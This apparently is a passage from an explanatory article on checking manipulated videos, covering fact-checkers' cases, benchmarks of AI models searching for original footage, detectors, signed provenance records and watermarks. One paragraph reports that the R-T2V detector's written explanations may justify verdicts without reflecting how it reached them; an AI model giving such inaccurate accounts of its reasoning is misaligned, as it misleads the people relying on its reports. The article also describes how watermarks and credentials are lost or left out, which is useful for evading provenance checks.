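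On 18 November 2026 an account on X posted a video in which the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, seems to pull back his hand as Vladimir Putin reaches for it. The post claimed that this had happened during a current visit by Putin to China. Lead Stories' *EDITED Video Falsely Shows Xi Refusing To Shake Hands With Putin* (2026) describes how the fact-checker Ed Payne tested the claim:

1. Payne ran a screenshot through Google's reverse image search, which looks for similar pictures online. It led to a Reuters video of the same scene, in which the two men shake hands.
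2. The scene took place on 31 August in Bishkek, Kyrgyzstan, beside a summit of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The organisation had posted its own video of the handshake that day.
3. Payne compared the two versions. The carpet, drapes, flags and suits were identical, so the clip showed the Bishkek meeting and not a similar one in November.
4. Payne searched Google News and Yahoo News and found no report of a refused handshake from an established outlet.

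The comparison showed that someone had altered the video, and the place and date showed that the post misrepresented it. The dispute was over what Xi did, not what anyone said, and the original recording settled it. The published check supports its verdict without a detector score or an explanation of how the forger removed the handshake.

The news search is the weakest step because its value depends on how likely reporters were to notice the event. Suppose 1% of genuine snubs at a summit go unreported, compared with 99% of invented ones. Finding no reports then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01 = 99 in favour of a fake. If the clip instead showed a remark at a private dinner, and 80% of genuine ones went unreported, the ratio would be 0.99 / 0.80, or about 1.2.

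### Earlier copies, transcripts and phone calls

Finding an earlier copy of a video can expose a face swap without analyzing its pixels. In November a video seemed to show the US representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez with her bare feet on a desk. According to Lead Stories' *Video Of AOC Is NOT Real Footage Of Her With Bare Feet* (2026), the clip originally showed an adult-content creator, and that version was online before the altered one. Such a search works when the forger started from a video already online, but it would find nothing if the forger had filmed an actor privately.

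The earliest copy can also show that a video is genuine. In September a Community Note on X wrongly said that a video of the actor Mel Gibson criticising California governor Gavin Newsom and Los Angeles mayor Karen Bass was fake. Lead Stories' *Mel Gibson Video Criticizing Gavin Newsom And Karen Bass Is NOT Fake* (2026) traced the recording to an upload from the summer of 2025 and ran six detection tools on that copy, all of which classified it as real. News outlets had also reported Gibson's remarks, which is stronger evidence than agreement among detectors.

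A transcript can show that a video is synthetic but that some of its words are genuine. In September a video showed Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance" and admitting that "things are bad". Lead Stories' *FAKE Video of JD Vance Asking For 'Another Chance'* (2026) concluded that the video was made with AI, but that Vance had asked for "another chance" at a summit. A detector's verdict alone could have led viewers to think that he never had. In other cases the original recording shows that none of the words are genuine. Full Fact's *Video of migrant saying he wants money, free house and English woman* (2026) found that a man filmed in Tunisia had said none of these things in the original clip.

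Sometimes the best way to check a video is to ask the supposed speaker. On 20 October 2026 an account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted a video accusing James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate in Texas, of sexually assaulting Lewis at school. Talarico had taught at that school, so checking the place and date would have made the story look more plausible. For Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), Payne telephoned the real Lewis, who said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. Hive rated the two videos in the post 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-generated. Those scores supported Lewis's statement that he was not in the video, but had no bearing on whether Talarico had abused him.

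Talarico's campaign did not reply immediately. A denial would have carried less weight than the phone call, because a campaign might also deny a true accusation. An admission is stronger evidence than a denial, since few offices would admit to remarks the politician never made.

### Can AI models do the search?

*When Seeing Is Not Believing* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can find a manipulated video's original footage and explain the changes. Its collection, EVID-Bench, contains 222 manipulated videos based on YouTube footage. The researchers made the face swaps with the program FaceFusion and the other AI alterations with the video generator Seedance 2.0. Nine professional editors made the rest by cutting and combining real footage. For each video, the team listed three to five false points that a complete explanation should include.

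The team kept only videos that models could not recognise as deceptive from the footage alone. Three researchers first rejected any videos with visible faults. Two leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, then examined each AI-altered video without web access, and the team kept it only if neither model noticed the manipulation. For the edited videos, in which every frame is authentic, Gemini summarised the video and GPT-5.5 checked whether the summary matched the false story the editor had intended.

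In the main test, nine models could search the web:

1. The model receives 64 frames, without sound, and writes a YouTube query based on details that are probably authentic, such as an event or a place.
2. The system downloads one result, and the model compares 16 frames from each video to judge whether the two are related.
3. If they are, the model compares 64 frames from each and lists what is false.
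4. The model decides whether it has explained everything. If not, it writes a new query, for up to six rounds.

Three AI models judged, by majority vote, which of the listed false points each answer had identified. On a sample of 182 points, their verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers agreed with those of human judges 94.5% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best overall.

| What the makers did | Videos | False points found | Videos explained completely |
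|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped a face | 24 | 11.11% | 4.17% |
| Inserted an AI-generated segment | 24 | 16.67% | 8.33% |
| Changed an object with AI | 24 | 13.89% | 4.17% |
| Left out an important part | 25 | 72.92% | 60.00% |
| Reordered events to reverse cause and effect | 25 | 55.32% | 36.00% |
| Rearranged shots to give a false impression | 25 | 74.00% | 52.00% |
| Joined unrelated videos into an invented story | 27 | 82.24% | 51.85% |
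| Added other footage to exaggerate or play down an event | 23 | 98.91% | 86.96% |
| Gave real footage a false time, place or attribution | 25 | 88.46% | 84.00% |
| All | 222 | 61.43% | 43.24% |

GPT-5.5 fully explained 55 of the 75 videos that combined several sources, but only 4 of the 72 with AI-generated material. An exaggerated event is easy to look up because it usually has a name or a place, and an honest report shows its true scale. The fake also differs greatly from the original, which lacks whole scenes that the fake contains.

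Face swaps are hard to detect by searching for the original video. If the model takes the false face as real, it may search for the wrong person. If it finds the original anyway, the two videos show the same room, clothes and gestures, and the model must detect a difference in one small area. Yu and colleagues found that models often missed such small changes. When a video contained an AI-generated segment, models tended to detect the extra material but attribute it to another real video. The filtering also contributed to these errors, since it had removed every AI alteration that GPT-5.5 could recognise by viewing.

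Unlike the models, people did better on the AI-altered videos than on those that combined several sources. Three researchers with video-editing experience, who could also search the web, checked 54 of the videos. They found 64.81% of the false points in the AI-altered videos and 48.00% in the combined ones, and they completely explained 37.04% of the videos. These figures are rough, with only 18 videos in each group, but they suggest that a person comparing two faces side by side can catch alterations the models miss.

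All 222 videos in the main test were manipulated, so the test did not penalize a model for suspecting every video. Yu and colleagues separately tested for false alarms on 60 authentic videos about the same topics. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly reported manipulation in ten of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three each. They give no such figure for GPT-5.5. Two detectors of AI-generated images, AIDE and UnivFD, flagged almost none of the manipulated videos when the researchers averaged their scores over 64 frames. When one suspicious frame was enough to flag a video, AIDE flagged between 59% and 71% of the manipulated videos, depending on the category, and 55% of the authentic ones.

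Reverse image search, which solved the handshake case, did poorly here. The researchers submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens and collected up to 160 web addresses, but these included the original video only 26% of the time. Text queries written by GPT-5.5 found it 60% of the time with at most six results. Google Lens works well when a frame matches a thumbnail or another picture on a web page, but search engines rarely index the frames inside a video. If searching with a screenshot finds nothing, a fact-checker should also search for the names, places and events in the clip.

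Searching longer did not always help. In a first-aid training video with three swapped faces, GPT-5.5 found all three swaps with six rounds. With eight rounds, it also retrieved an unrelated first-aid tutorial, began comparing the wrong videos, and found only one swap.

The test differs from checking a politician's speech. None of its six topics is politics, and the models received no sound, so they could not compare a speech with a transcript. The editors also chose footage that a search could find. Stronger models have come out since June, including Astra from OpenAI, so 43.24% probably understates what a current system could do. Yu and colleagues expected later models to recognise some of the videos without searching.

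### Generated news videos

*From Cheap Fakes to Pure Synthesis* (Luo, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes three further problems that text-to-video models create for a checker who relies on searching. A generated picture can match a false story exactly, so comparing the two finds no conflict. A true story can come with generated pictures, so a search confirms the event and the checker may accept the video too. A forger can also invent an event so minor or so recent that a search finds nothing about it.

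To test detectors on such videos, the researchers started from FakeSV, the collection of short news videos. They kept each video's text and used the generator HunyuanVideo to make a five-second replacement for the footage. The resulting dataset, PS-FNVD, has four parts.

| Text | Pictures | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| True | Real footage | 1,687 |
| False | Misused or edited footage (cheap fake) | 1,631 |
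| False | Generated to match the text | 1,631 |
| True | Generated, often more dramatic than the event | 1,687 |

Each text appears once with its original footage and once with generated footage, so a program cannot identify the generated videos from the text alone. For example, a report of a minor earthquake might appear with generated footage of a tsunami.

Detectors had to classify each video as real, a cheap fake or generated. Half of the videos are generated, so always answering "generated" would be right about 50% of the time. Four general-purpose models without web search scored between 29% and 31%. Three systems that searched the web, all based on the older model GPT-4o, scored 54.6%, 66.2% and 66.9%. Luo and colleagues attribute the three systems' limited accuracy to events that leave no trace online. That may be part of the reason, but the dataset has no separate group of such events,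 and the researchers do not report how often a search found nothing. One of the three systems also received only the first frame of each video.

The R-T2V detector was right 84.8% of the time without searching. It recognised 331 of 332 generated videos, but only 112 of 159 real ones and 120 of 173 cheap fakes (misused footage). Most of its errors were therefore between real news and cheap fakes, where evidence about the event would help most. It did so well on generated videos partly because they all came from the generator that supplied its training examples. It caught 93.5% of 307 clips from five other generators, ranging from 77.0% for Sora to 100% for Kling. On a collection of TikTok news videos, it was right 49.1% of the time, worse than the 58.6% of the model it started from.

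R-T2V also writes an explanation for each verdict, but the explanation may justify the verdict without being the reason R-T2V reached it. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in R-T2V's training examples after receiving the correct labels. In one published example, R-T2V's explanation refers to "the true label", although R-T2V had not been given one.

A case from November shows why an event and the footage of it need separate checks. A Facebook video showed a crowd in Gosport, England, chanting "Deport" at an anti-immigration protest. According to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated* (2026), real protests had taken place in the town, so a search for the event would have supported the post. An image search for a still from the video found no matching news reports, and the video's caption labelled it as AI-generated.

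*Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model looks for contradictions inside the video and another searches the web. The two tasks are separated because a single model's initial judgement of the video might bias its reading of the search results. A small network then weighs both reports. The system was modestly more accurate than its best rival, by 0.7 percentage points on FakeSV and 2.3 on the TikTok collection.

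### Signed records and hidden marks

Evidence about a file's origin can also travel with the file. A provenance credential is a signed record of where a file came from and how people edited it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a cross-industry group, and camera makers and news organisations use it as well as AI companies. A credential works roughly as follows:

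1. The camera or program computes a hash of the picture or sound, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content.
2. It puts the hash into a record with other facts, such as the tool and the time.
3. It signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, which identifies the signer.

A valid credential shows that the signer vouched for this record and that nobody has changed the content or the record since. It does not show that the scene was genuine, because a camera that films a deepfake on a screen could sign the recording correctly.

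Although credentials are hard to forge, a video can easily lose them. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, resizing, screenshots and file format changes among the causes. A missing credential is therefore almost no evidence that a video is fake. If 2% of the genuine clips on a platform still had credentials and no fakes did, a missing credential would have a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.98, or about 1.02, in favour of a fake.

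A watermark is a hidden signal that a generator puts into the picture or sound itself, so it can survive a screenshot. A simple version shows how a detector can find a signal too faint to notice. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, and their brightness has a standard deviation of 50. The generator adds 1 to about half of the pixels and subtracts 1 from the rest, following a secret pattern. The detector multiplies each pixel by +1 or −1 according to that pattern and averages the results. In an unmarked picture the average is close to 0, with random variation of about 50 / √1,000,000 = 0.05. In a marked picture it is about 1, which is 20 times the random variation. If someone crops the picture to 10,000 pixels, the variation rises to 0.5, and an average of 1 is only twice that, so it no longer stands out clearly.

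SynthID, a more elaborate watermark from Google DeepMind, marks images, video and sound from Google's tools. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, the mark usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression but may disappear after many alterations. OpenAI added SynthID to its generated images in May 2026 and to its generated audio in July.

Fact-checkers already use these marks. For Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (6 October 2026), Sarah Thompson uploaded a thumbnail from the video to OpenAI Verify, a free tool that looks for OpenAI's credentials and watermarks. It found a SynthID mark, and Lead Stories concluded that the video was made with OpenAI tools. Hive separately rated a nine-second clip 92.7% likely to be AI-generated.

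According to OpenAI's help page, the watermark shows that one of its tools probably processed the content, but not whether the tool generated it or how much it changed. Verify accepts images, audio and PDF files but not video, and OpenAI has discontinued its video generator, Sora. The bear video may have started as an OpenAI image that another company's program animated. Someone could also take a still from a politician's genuine speech, make a small edit with ChatGPT and present the resulting watermark as proof that the speech was fake. A fact-checker should therefore test a frame taken directly from the video in question.

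If Verify finds nothing, the content may still come from OpenAI, because the watermark may have been too weak to survive or the tool may never have added one. It may also come from another company. Verify detects only OpenAI's marks, and Google's Gemini detects only SynthID marks from Google's tools, so a fact-checker has to try each service. People who run an open-source generator on their own computers can leave out the watermark. A fact-checker can extract the soundtrack of a suspected lip-sync fake and submit it as audio, but Verify generally works best on 10 to 60 seconds of sound, and one altered sentence may last only three seconds.

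OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that neither kind of signal shows whether a caption is accurate. An accurate translation in a marked AI voice would carry the same watermark as one with an invented promise. A credential can help a little more because it may include a date. If the old footage of Iranian protesters had carried a signed record from December 2025, a viewer who opened the record could have seen that the video did not show protests in the autumn of 2026. But the person who posted the footage could have removed the record by taking a screen recording. A credential would not have helped with the Obama interview, where the false claim was about the meaning of his answers.
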